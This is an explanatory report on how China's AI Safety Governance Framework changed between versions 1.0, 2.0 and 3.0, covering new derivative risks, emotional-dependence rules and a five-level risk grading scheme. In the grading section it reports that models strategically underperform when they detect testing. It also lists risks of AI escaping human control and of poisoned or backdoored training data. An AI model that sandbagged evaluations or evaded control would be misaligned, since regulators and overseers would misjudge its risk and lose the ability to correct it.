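# Changes from version 1.0 to version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework

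## What are the two versions of the framework, and who wrote them?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to manage them. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and Framework 3.0, the current text, on 14 September 2026. Each version lists risks, from biased training data to AI that escapes human control, and the steps that developers, companies, users and government bodies should take in response.

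Framework 2.0 keeps the design of 1.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, most of the changes stem from the addition of a third category of risk, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, and a scheme for grading risks by severity. The drafters also wrote more about extreme risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. They reorganized the safety guidelines by stage of an AI system's life, from development to use, instead of by type of reader as in 1.0.

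### The institutions and the releases

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes standards and formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the government agency for national standards. It usually works on documents like the agency's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025.

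The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator behind the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. They place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, under the CAC. So although TC260 formally belongs to the standards system, it seems to take its direction on AI from the CAC. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary with a translation of the CAC's announcement of 2.0, this arrangement suits the CAC, which has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI and can maintain its influence in the meantime through the yearly framework.

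TC260 released both versions during National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, an annual CAC campaign, but a different body organised the drafting each time. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the work on 1.0 and gathered input from across the AI field. According to the CAC's announcement, CNCERT/CC organised the work on 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, bringing together AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Version 2.0 is still a TC260 technical document. TC260 released it at the main forum of the 2025 week, whose main events were in Kunming, Yunnan province, as Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) had announced a week earlier.

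Framework 3.0 appeared at the opening ceremony of the 2026 week, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) places in Jinan, Shandong province. This time TC260 did the organising itself, again under the CAC's guidance. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and mentions other institutes and companies without naming them. It is unclear whether CNCERT/CC is among them.

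TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) opens by stating that its purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement that China issued in October 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry supporting discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The last of version 1.0's governance measures also calls for building such an institution "within the United Nations framework". The official announcements of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention the Initiative again, though it is disputed whether the framework chiefly addresses foreign governments or Chinese agencies.

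The framework is not binding, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes version 2.0 as voluntary guidance. Standards writers use it as a plan for later technical standards, and regulators can measure companies against it, as the law professor Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Guidance can become a standard quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Zeng, Liang and Zhang, who describe a similar, wider shift in Chinese AI policy from "soft law first" towards a combination of guidance and binding rules.

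### The design both versions share

Both versions have five main parts: principles, a classification of risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures and safety guidelines. The English text of version 1.0 shows what each part covers.

Version 1.0 opens with a list of general aims, followed by four principles. In the list, "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" comes directly before a pledge to make preventing risk the starting point and ultimate goal. TC260 does not say what should happen when the two conflict. The four principles commit the government to tolerating new technology within limits, adjusting quickly as risks change, combining technical and managerial controls, and cooperating internationally. In version 2.0 the drafters added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

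The classification in 1.0 covers 26 risks in two equal groups. Thirteen are inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology itself: in models and algorithms, in data, or in the surrounding systems of chips and software. They range from hallucination, where a model presents invented content as fact, to foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. The other thirteen are application risks, which arise when people use, misuse or attack AI. TC260 sorted these by where the harm falls, under the headings of cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. "Cognitive" risks include personalised feeds that narrow what people see and the use of fake news against another country. The third category, derivative risks, arrived only with 2.0. (Geopolitechs credits 1.0 with all three, but the 2024 text has two.)

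The technical countermeasures come next. Version 1.0 has 21 for developers, service providers and users to carry out, such as keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. The ten governance measures that follow are policy tools, such as the registration of certain AI systems, emergency plans for AI incidents and the training of specialists.

The main text ends with the safety guidelines. In version 1.0, these are 35 pieces of advice for four audiences: developers, service providers, users in sensitive sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and the general public. Under these guidelines, developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and members of the public should read the terms of service and guard children against addiction.

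A table at the end of 1.0 links risks to countermeasures and governance measures. The first risk listed is explainability. TC260 says the inner workings of deep learning are so complex that nobody can fully predict or trace the outputs, which makes it hard to correct a fault quickly or establish who is accountable for it. The table matches this risk with countermeasure 4.1.1(a), under which developers should keep improving explainability until they can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and results. It also lists two governance measures, a programme of research into transparency and error correction in AI decisions (5.6) and a general system for responsible research and use, including ethical review (5.4). The guidelines have no column in the table, but under one of them service providers should prepare explanations where an AI decision has a significant impact.

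Each line of the table therefore links a problem to a technical task and a public policy, but some links are more useful than others. For explainability, the countermeasure largely restates the problem as an instruction, with no method and no threshold for success. Other countermeasures poorly match the risk. One real-world risk covers AI errors and breakdowns in finance, energy, transport and medicine. Its only technical countermeasure in the table is 4.2.2(b), which calls for better tracing of how people end up using AI systems, to keep them out of weapons manufacture and similar uses. That would do little about a diagnostic tool that hallucinates. The governance column is even less specific, because TC260 assigned measures by group, so all thirteen application risks share the same five. The table is useful as an index to the document, but it isn't a worked-out safety plan.

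Geopolitechs calls 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "instruction manual". This overstates the difference, because 1.0 already contained a lot of practical advice, though much of it is too general to follow. Version 2.0 kept the pairing of particular risks with technical countermeasures, which Sheehan and Singer regard as the core of the newer version.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also keeps the five parts in the same order. It groups both risks and countermeasures under three headings: inherent, application and derivative. Two of its three appendices cover topics introduced in 2.0, grading and the principles of trustworthy AI. The other is a new framework for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

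### Why a revision came after one year

In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that AI was changing fast enough to make it "necessary to continuously update control measures", and it invited everyone concerned to help refine the text. Wen, speaking to CCTV News, described the resulting schedule of one version a year as small steps at a quick pace.

In the preface to 2.0, the drafters wrote that breakthroughs in AI since version 1.0 had gone "beyond expectation", as Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* for the state newspaper China Daily. They pointed to two developments. The first was high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering and so manage much harder tasks. The second was the open release of small, efficient models that perform well, which lowers the barrier to deploying AI because anyone can download them and run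 them on modest equipment. The drafters added that the forms and scale of the risks, and people's understanding of them, were changing rapidly.

Reasoning models make AI systems more capable of both good and harm, while small open models let more people run such systems, including people whom no service provider supervises. Sheehan and Singer attribute the framework's new attention to open models to how quickly Chinese developers spread them. The drafters of 2.0 were thus reacting largely to the success of China's own AI industry.

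Some of that industry helped write the text. The acknowledgments of 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer describe them, include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. These companies would have to follow any standard later based on the document, so their involvement probably makes its measures more practicable. It may also make them milder, although the published record does not show who argued for what. Not every sentence of 2.0 can be taken as the settled view of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer treat the document as evidence of how the Chinese party-state works towards an understanding of a new technology before it settles on a policy.

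Expert commentaries published around the release also give some indication of what the drafters intended. Jiang draws on one that the CAC posted on its website, by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and another by Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Both strongly emphasize the new material on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer find such commentaries useful for seeing how influential scholars read the text, but an imperfect guide to what regulators will do with it.

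### Safety, security and the English texts

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, and security concerns attackers and threats to the state. TC260 chose "safety" for its official English title. The lawyer Liza Mark used "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), which introduced version 1.0 to clients of an American law firm.

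Either translation is acceptable, and TC260 uses both words in the English text of 1.0. One heading is "Safety and security risks", and a single sentence includes both "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats". Because *anquan* has both meanings, the framework covers subjects that readers may not expect if they know "AI safety" as the study of how advanced systems might go wrong. It lists stolen models, leaked state data, interrupted chip supplies and threats to "ideological security" alongside machines seizing control from humans.

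Both versions have official English texts. TC260 supplied the translation of 1.0, and the file of 2.0 includes the English after the Chinese, as does the file of 3.0. Readers without Chinese can use these translations to compare the versions closely, but the translations are not always consistent. For example, in the table of contents of 3.0, the third category of risk is translated as "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the countermeasures, although the Chinese word is *yansheng* (衍生) in both. A new English word in a later version is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy unless the Chinese wording has changed too.

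## Which risks does version 2.0 add or move?

Version 2.0 adds a category called derivative risk, which covers eight concerns according to published accounts. Four of them are not in 1.0's risk list: AI's consumption of electricity, land and water; the weakening of people's own ability to learn and create; research ethics; and emotional dependence on human-like systems. The other four come from 1.0's "ethical risks", a group of three entries on discrimination, social order and loss of control. Version 2.0 moves these subjects into the new category and adds a separate entry on jobs, which 1.0 mentioned only under social order.

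The whole list grew much less than the new category suggests. Sheehan and Singer put the total at nearly thirty risks, compared with 26 in version 1.0. Replacing three ethical entries with eight derivative ones would alone bring it to 31. So if each of the eight concerns has its own entry, the drafters must have merged or removed at least two entries elsewhere, and more if they also added any there. Sheehan and Singer's figure is approximate and they do not explain how they counted, but it suggests that the drafters rearranged the list as much as they lengthened it.

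### How derivative risks differ from application risks

In Framework 3.0, TC260 explains the three risk categories by describing AI in three ways. As information technology, AI inevitably has weaknesses in its models, data and equipment, which are the inherent risks. As a production tool, it can be used mistakenly, excessively or maliciously, which creates application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms, and might even escape human control. TC260 calls these effects derivative risks. SESEC links this category in version 2.0 to the large-scale adoption of AI.

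An application risk usually involves something going wrong at a particular point, such as when a fraudster clones a voice, an employee pastes company secrets into a chatbot, or a hospital's AI misreads a scan and a patient comes to harm. A derivative risk can build up while every system works as intended and everyone obeys the rules. For example, AI might read scans so well that young doctors never learn to do it themselves. Nobody has misused the AI, and no single developer or hospital caused the loss of skill, so responsibility is harder to assign. A developer can repair a faulty model, but can't decide how many data centres a province builds or how many clerks its customers employ.

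The new category removed an inconsistency in 1.0. In that version, TC260 traced all risks to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI", but its application risks included the possibility that AI would change people's views on work and on having children, which requires neither a flaw nor misuse. TC260 had put several effects of this kind under the ethical heading, and in 2.0 it moved them to the new category, which fits them better.

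The boundary is still unclear in places. Jiang writes that AI "misuse" could disrupt employment, but the passage Jiang quotes from 2.0 describes a general economic shift that could happen without misuse. In 1.0, TC260 listed the "information cocoons" that personalised feeds create as an application risk, although ordinary, lawful services can produce them. Neither Jiang nor SESEC mentions them among the derivative risks of 2.0. Loss of control also fits awkwardly, because a single system could escape its operators' control before many people had adopted it.

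Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher whose commentary the CAC posted, saw the category as widening AI safety beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" to include social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival.

Geopolitechs attributes derivative risks to 1.0 and gives four examples: job displacement, the electricity that data centres use, students who lose creativity by relying on AI, and AI that develops self-awareness. Only self-awareness is plainly in 1.0's risk list, where TC260 put it under application risks. The list mentions employment only as a matter of changing attitudes, energy only as an industry that uses AI, and creativity not at all. The four examples match the derivative risks in 2.0, so Geopolitechs probably read the later classification back into the earlier text. A principle in 1.0 supports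 this explanation, since it commits TC260 to identifying risks from "two perspectives", the technology and its application, while the same principle in 3.0 names three perspectives.

### The two lists side by side

The table compares entries and concerns in version 2.0, as four published accounts describe them, with the closest entry in version 1.0. The first eight rows cover the derivative risks. The other five cover only the clearest points of comparison in the inherent and application categories. The numbers in brackets come from version 1.0.

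| Risk in Framework 2.0 | Closest entry in 1.0 | Change | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling value of labour and demand for it | Social order (3.2.4b), which mentions views on employment | Split off and rewritten | Jiang; Sheehan and Singer |
| Strain on electricity, land and water | None | New | Jiang |
| Amplified bias | Discrimination and the "intelligence divide" (3.2.4a) | Moved | SESEC |
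| Harm to learning, research and creativity | None | New | Sheehan and Singer |
| Research ethics in biology and genetics | None | New | Sheehan and Singer |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI | None | New | Jiang |
| Challenge to the social order | Social order (3.2.4b) | Moved, with little change in wording | Jiang |
| Self-aware AI that competes with humans for control | AI becoming uncontrollable (3.2.4c) | Moved and reworded | Jiang |
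| Loss of control over knowledge of weapons | Misuse of dual-use technologies (3.2.2c) | Reworded | Jiang |
| Defects that spread from open-source models | Flaws passed on when developers reuse models (3.2.1e) | Reworded | Sheehan and Singer |
| "Malicious models" that criminals train | AI in illegal and criminal activities (3.2.2b) | New material | Sheehan and Singer |
| Hallucinated output | Unreliable output (3.1.1e) | Kept | Geopolitechs |
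| Spread of deepfakes | Confusing facts and bypassing identity checks (3.2.1b) | Kept | Geopolitechs |

None of the four accounts names a risk that the drafters removed entirely. TC260 lists 17 inherent risks in the current text, version 3.0, and all 13 from version 1.0 are still there in some form, which suggests that the drafters removed few, if any, inherent risks.

| Inherent risk in Framework 1.0 | Where it stands in Framework 3.0 |
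|---|---|
| Explainability | Kept, under algorithms |
| Bias and discrimination | Kept, under algorithms |
| Robustness | Kept, under algorithms |
| Stealing and tampering | Split between attacks on models and the security of computing power |
| Unreliable output | Kept, as "hallucination" |
| Adversarial attack | Merged with the insertion of malicious instructions |
| Illegal collection and use of data | Split between unclear data sources and improper data processing |
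| Improper content and poisoning in training data | Split into two entries |
| Unregulated data annotation | Kept |
| Data leakage | Merged into improper data processing |
| Defects and backdoors | Kept, as the security of components |
| Computing infrastructure | Kept, as the security of computing power |
| Supply chain | Kept, with interrupted services added |

Some of these changes alter the number of entries without changing the underlying concerns. In 1.0, for example, a single entry covered both harmful material in the training data and deliberate poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data to change how the model behaves. In 3.0 these are two entries, because harmful material can also get in by accident. Data leakage lost its own entry, though TC260 still warns that a model can reveal personal information stored in its parameters. The merging in 2.0 may well have reduced the number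 of entries without dropping any concerns.

Four of the inherent risks in 3.0 have no direct counterpart among the thirteen: unreliable safety mechanisms, models that behave in ways their developers did not expect, false information about individuals, and defects in synthetic (computer-generated) training data. If developers add synthetic data to a training set without checking it, the model can drift away from the real world, forget rare cases and accumulate errors. TC260 adds that someone might work out the original data from the synthetic data.

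TC260 changed the order of the application risks more visibly. Version 1.0 began with cyberspace and the real world, while version 2.0 begins with two kinds of system, AI agents and embodied AI (robots, vehicles and other machines that act physically). Wen told CCTV News that people used to carry their behaviour from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas what agents do in virtual space now has effects outside it. If so, the old division between cyberspace and real-world risks had become harder to maintain.

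### Jobs and the social order

The risk list in version 1.0 mentions employment once, in the entry on "challenging traditional social order". TC260 wrote that AI may bring tremendous changes in "production tools and relations", speed up the restructuring of traditional industries, and transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". TC260 stated a concern that changes in industries and attitudes would disturb a stable society, but did not say that people might lose their jobs.

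In a passage that Jiang quotes, version 2.0 argues that as capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, the value of labour weakens and demand for "traditional labor" falls markedly. This describes more than a temporary wave of layoffs. If labour becomes less valuable compared with capital and data, people who live on wages lose ground to those who own machines and information, even if most wage earners still have work. The quoted passage does not name the occupations at risk, estimate the size of the decline, set a date for it or mention the new jobs that AI might create.

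Sheehan and Singer call the new passage a "marked upgrade" over the brief and ambiguous reference in 1.0. That is fair as far as jobs are concerned, but the drafters added this specific warning without removing the general one. Jiang quotes a sentence from 2.0 that is nearly identical to the old one. Both sentences cover industries and views on employment, childbirth and education, and both appear under the heading of social order. The small differences in English may come from the translation, since Jiang's version of the labour passage also differs from the one that Sheehan and Singer quote.

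Both entries use Marxist terms. The "forces of production" are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to make things, and the "relations of production" are the ways it organises ownership and work. In Marxist theory, a change in the forces eventually upsets the relations, and with them the social order. A Chinese official would therefore find it natural to treat falling demand for labour as a question of social stability as well as household income.

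Chinese regulation had already shown some concern about labour. Sheehan and Singer write that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with labour effects, privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. They also note that 2.0 appeared while the party was promoting its AI+ Plan, which aims to upgrade the economy, society and government through AI. The entry on labour thus describes a likely harm from a policy the government is pursuing. The problem the drafters describe would arise even if every company adopted AI responsibly, so it is difficult to address through rules for individual products.

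### Electricity, land and water

Version 2.0 adds a risk concerning the physical resources that ordinary computing uses. According to Jiang, it warns that problems such as the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" are accelerating the consumption of electricity, land and water, and describes this as a challenge to both the balance of resources and "green, low-carbon development". Version 1.0 has no equivalent entry. Its nearest phrase, "malicious consumption of computing resources", refers to attackers using up a system's computing power, which TC260 still lists among the inherent risks in 3.0.

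By using the word "disorderly", the drafters blamed badly coordinated building and did not suggest that China should use less AI. On this view, a data centre in a region with spare power and water might cause little concern, while the same building in a dry region or on an overloaded grid would take resources from other users. Better planning would help with these shortages but would do less about emissions if total demand kept rising. Geopolitechs lists both energy consumption and carbon emissions among the risks in 2.0.

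This is also the entry furthest from the usual meaning of AI safety, since the harm does not depend on a model's behavior. A perfectly accurate and obedient system would need the same electricity. TC260 kept the subject in version 3.0, which defines derivative risk to include effects on the natural environment.

### Discrimination, learning and research

In version 1.0, TC260 listed discrimination as both an inherent risk and an ethical risk. It treated discrimination as inherent when the fault was in the system, because developers had built in their own prejudices or poor data had led to biased results. The ethical risk came from organisations, which can use AI to analyse people's behaviour, social status, economic status and personality, sort them into groups and treat the groups differently. In the same entry, TC260 warned of a wider "intelligence divide" between regions that benefit from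 AI and regions that do not.

SESEC places bias amplification among the derivative risks of 2.0, so the social side of bias moved with the other risks under the ethical heading. The move makes sense because fixing the technical fault would not necessarily remove the social harm. A lender could have a model that predicts repayment accurately for every group and still use it to shut poor districts out of credit. A region could fall behind because it has fewer computers and engineers. In 3.0, TC260 keeps the technical side as an inherent risk and explains that bias can enter when developers choose which features a model considers and how much weight each one gets.

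Version 2.0 adds a warning that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. The risk list in version 1.0 mentioned education only to say that AI might transform traditional views of it. The new entry concerns ability rather than opinion. For example, a student who always asks a model for the answer may hand in better essays but become a worse writer. SESEC summarises the entry as a threat to education and innovation, so the concern seems to extend beyond schools.

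Version 2.0 also adds a risk concerning research ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. Sheehan and Singer explain that these risks arise as biological information becomes more widely accessible. Version 1.0 called for ethical review as a governance measure but did not list unethical research as a risk. Its closest entry covered the misuse of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) and focused on weapons. The new entry appears to also cover research not intended to produce weapons, such as using AI to plan an experiment on human genes that no ethics committee would approve. Universities and hospitals can require their own staff to get ethics approval, but they have much less influence over people outside them.

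### Emotional dependence and the rules that followed

Version 2.0 also warns about AI products that imitate human interaction. According to the passage Jiang quotes, users can become emotionally dependent on such products, and this dependence then shapes their behaviour and creates social and ethical risks. Version 1.0 listed a different risk from human-like AI, that people might not realise they were dealing with a machine. Clear labels can reduce that confusion, but they help less with dependence, because someone can know that a companion is artificial and still be unable to give it up. Version 1.0 did tell the public to guard children against addiction to AI, but only in its closing guidelines.

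Of the derivative concerns, this one has the clearest connection to binding rules. In December 2025, three months after the release of 2.0, the CAC published draft rules for services that simulate human personality and interaction. According to *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, providers would have to remind users conspicuously that they are talking to AI at first use, at each new login and whenever a user shows signs of excessive dependence. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companionship services would have to provide an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by button or keyword.

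These duties go well beyond the general warning in 2.0, though they leave most of the decision to the user. A lonely person could dismiss the two-hour notice and carry on. The duty to detect dependence is more demanding because a provider has to watch how people behave. That may protect vulnerable users, but it also gives companies a reason to study those users' emotional state closely.

The CAC followed the draft with final Interim Measures in 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* compares the two texts and finds that the focus moved from high-risk users to high-risk services and functions. Many of the draft's provisions covered how a provider should respond when an individual user showed signs of dependence or self-harm. The final rules connect these duties to training data controls, ethics review, security assessments and app store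 supervision. This broader approach suits a derivative risk, since a product that encourages attachment affects all its users, not only those in crisis. The regulators also relaxed some strict requirements, including one that a human take over in extreme situations. Geopolitechs considers the final measures more mature overall.

It is hard to say how much the entry in 2.0 contributed to these rules. The CAC guided the drafting of the framework and then wrote the rules, so both may reflect a concern that its officials already had. The rules also have other purposes. According to an interview published by Fudan University, a CAC official explained that the measures should promote the sound development of human-like services while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. The interview lists cybersecurity and information security, as well as emotional dependence,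 as growing problems. Still, a subject absent from the 2024 risk list came under specific legal duties within about two years.

In 3.0, TC260 extended the concern to robots that provide companionship, care or help around the home, which it lists under embodied AI, an application risk heading. Their human-like design can mislead people about what they are, lead to breaches of physical boundaries, and encourage emotional dependence and manipulation. TC260 adds that it may be unclear who is responsible when someone suffers psychological harm. Emotional dependence can therefore count as an application risk when it arises from a particular robot, and as a derivative risk when the concern is its effect on society.

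The derivative category (section 2.3 of 3.0) takes up about three of the nineteen pages on risks in the English text, compared with about ten for application risks.

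## How does version 2.0 grade risks?

Version 2.0 grades how serious risks are, using three criteria and five levels. Version 1.0 said only that China should grade AI systems and register some of them, and it provided no scale. Published descriptions of the 2.0 scheme include no numerical cut-offs, no rule for combining the criteria and no duties for each level. TC260 addressed some of these gaps in a draft national standard in July 2026.

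### The clause in version 1.0

Before the framework was published, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had called for a system to test and assess risk levels, and for managing AI by type and grade. *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (郭 and 冯, 2026), an article on AI in schools, quotes the passage.

In version 1.0, TC260 covered grading in section 5.1, the first of the ten governance measures. Under this measure, China should classify and grade AI systems according to their "features, functions, and application scenarios" and set up a testing system based on risk levels. It should also control what people use AI for, with requirements for particular users and situations. Finally, it should register any AI system that is used in specific industries or whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached "a certain threshold". Registered systems would need safety protections at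 every stage from design to maintenance.

TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and named no industries. It also did not specify whether computing capacity meant the computing power used to train a model or to run it. The two can differ enormously, since a model that took months to train in a data centre may run on a laptop.

The table at the end of version 1.0 links tiered management to all thirteen application risks but to none of the inherent ones. This fits the tiered-management clause, which bases grades largely on what systems do and where people use them. Under safety guideline 6.3(a), users in key sectors should also "conduct risk assessments and grading" before they adopt AI. Version 1.0 had no common scale, so each ministry or power company would have had to invent its own.

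SESEC says the framework moved from grading AI systems in version 1.0 to grading AI risks in version 2.0. This is broadly right, although section 5.1 of version 1.0 already mentions "AI risk levels" and its guideline for key sectors also concerns risks. The clearer change is that version 2.0 names the levels.

It is unclear whether version 2.0 keeps the registration threshold. It does retain tiered management, since Geopolitechs lists "sector-specific classification and grading" among its governance measures, but Geopolitechs, SESEC, and Sheehan and Singer do not mention a threshold for registration. The threshold's two conditions resemble two of the new grading criteria. Computing and reasoning capacity is close to "level of intelligence", and the industry is part of the "application scenario". The drafters may have turned the test for registration into a more general test of risk, or kept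 the duty to register in a passage that commentators did not mention. In 3.0, none of the five headings for governance measures mentions grading or registration, though either could come under "Strengthening measures for AI safety management".

Separate rules already require many services in China to register, so dropping the threshold would not have ended registration. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reports that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, and total filings under the algorithm rules have passed 6,000.

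### The three criteria and the five levels

Version 2.0 grades risks by three criteria: application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale, in SESEC's wording. Sheehan and Singer list the same three but call the first the "nature of application". Section 5.1 of version 1.0 already included scenario. Level of intelligence roughly replaces its "features" and "functions", and scale is new.

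The application scenario criterion covers where and why people use a system. The same language model might suggest recipes in one product and drug doses in another, and a wrong dose could kill someone. This criterion therefore mainly reflects how much harm a failure would do.

Level of intelligence is harder to interpret. According to China Briefing, the corresponding term in the draft standard of July 2026 covers both capability and autonomy. These can affect risk in opposite ways. A more capable diagnostic model makes fewer mistakes, but if it also acts without waiting for a doctor, fewer of its remaining mistakes get caught. Grouping capability with autonomy makes sense if more capable systems also tend to get more freedom to act, as AI agents do, but less sense for a very accurate system that only gives advice.

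Application scale could mean the number of users or installations, or the share of an essential service that depends on one system. Each arguably matters. A chatbot with millions of users can spread the same error to all of them, while software with only a dozen operators may control a regional power grid.

Together the criteria work as a rough substitute for an estimate of expected harm, which one could write as:

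expected harm per year = number of uses × chance that a use goes wrong × harm when it does

Scale relates to the first term, intelligence to the second and scenario to the third. The advantage of using these substitutes is that a regulator can often judge them before anything has gone wrong. The operator of a new AI product knows which industry it serves and has some idea how many people use it, but hardly anyone knows how often it will fail.

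The same approach can miss a risk that is severe but small in scale. A research model with twenty users, all biologists, would score low on scale even if it could help one of them make a pathogen. Open-source models are also hard to grade on scale, because developers cannot count how many copies are running once people have downloaded them.

Tests can underestimate a model's intelligence. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports and warns that some models strategically lower their performance when they detect that they are being tested. Such a model could receive a lower grade than it should, and the error would be largest for the kind of system that most needs a high grade.

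SESEC gives the five levels as:

1. low risk
2. moderate risk
3. considerable risk
4. major risk
5. extremely serious risk

The labels rank risks but don't define how far apart the levels are. In English, "considerable" and "major" are near synonyms, so a reader would need examples or numbers to tell them apart. None of the labels amounts to a ban, so someone still has to decide whether a system with an "extremely serious" risk may operate.

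### What the scheme left undecided

The CAC's announcement of 2.0, as translated by Geopolitechs, refers to "refining and optimizing risk categories" but only to "exploring risk grading methods". "Exploring" is accurate, because the scheme, as SESEC and Sheehan and Singer describe it, has no cut-offs, such as a number of users above which scale counts as large. They also report no rule for cases where the criteria point to different grades, as when a simple program performs a dangerous job.

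Their accounts also don't identify who assigns the grade. The developer knows the model best, the operator knows how people use it, and a regulator has the least reason to understate the danger. Each could assign a different grade, particularly when a developer sells one model to many operators.

It is also unclear what follows from a grade. SESEC expects grading to allow more targeted safety measures but does not list any for each level, and version 2.0 seems not to set fixed consequences. Version 1.0 had no grading scale, but its consequences were more definite, because a system that crossed its threshold would have had to register and maintain protections throughout its life.

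### An illustration with two systems

This hypothetical example does not come from TC260. A hospital uses software to sort 200 emergency patients a day by urgency. The software suggests a category and a nurse confirms it. A company runs a companion chatbot for 20 million people. The chatbot remembers past conversations but can't do anything outside the chat. A reader might score each system from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious) on each criterion as follows.

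| Criterion | Hospital triage system | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 4: emergency care | 2: private conversation |
| Level of intelligence | 1: one narrow task, and a nurse decides | 3: open conversation, no power to act |
| Application scale | 1: one hospital | 4: 20 million users |
| Result if the highest score counts | 4: major | 4: major |
| Result if the average counts | 2: moderate | 3: considerable |

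Two readers could agree on all six scores and still grade the systems differently. A reader who takes the highest score would call both systems major risks. One who takes the average would rate the chatbot as riskier than the triage system, and would call the triage system a moderate risk even though it can send a heart attack patient to the back of the queue. Averaging understates that risk because the system's low scores for intelligence and scale offset the danger of its setting. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish a system with one serious feature from a system with three.

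The scores are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as entertainment would give its scenario a 2, but someone considering its lonely teenage users might well give it a 4, since the framework lists emotional dependence as a derivative risk. With a 4, the chatbot's average would be 3.67, and the reader would need a rule for rounding.

The triage system's grade depends heavily on what is being graded. If the manufacturer sells the same software to 500 hospitals, its scale score might rise from 1 to 4 and its average from 2 to 3, although nothing has changed for patients in the first hospital. The grade also depends on how the nurse uses the software. On a quiet day the nurse may check each suggestion properly, but on a crowded night they may accept nearly all of them, in effect leaving the decision to the software. A reader who assumes a crowded night would therefore give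 the software a higher autonomy score.

### The draft standard of July 2026

TC260 soon began work on a more precise method. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading risk. The draft, *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application Security*, came out for public comment on 15 July 2026, about ten months later.

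The draft separates classification from grading, which the framework combines. According to China Briefing, developers and operators first classify an application by its scenario, its intelligence and its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. They then grade it by the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact.

| | Framework 2.0 | Draft standard of July 2026 |
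|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Application scenario, level of intelligence, application scale | Probability and severity, after classification by scenario, task and intelligence |
| Level 1 | Low | Low |
| Level 2 | Moderate | General |
| Level 3 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
| Level 4 | Major | Major |
| Level 5 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |
| Rule for the overall level | None reported | The highest and strictest applies |
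| Who grades | Not reported | Developers and operators |

The levels are probably the same five in both documents, translated differently into English. The criteria have changed more. Scenario and intelligence have moved to the first step, and scale is no longer a heading in China Briefing's account. Scale may still count toward severity, since a failure that affects a million people is worse than one that affects ten.

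TC260 combines several results using the "highest and strictest" rule, so a developer cannot offset a major risk of physical injury with low risks elsewhere. Many applications will probably end up in the upper levels, because most complex products have at least one serious weakness. A regulator with limited staff would then need another way to choose which ones to inspect first.

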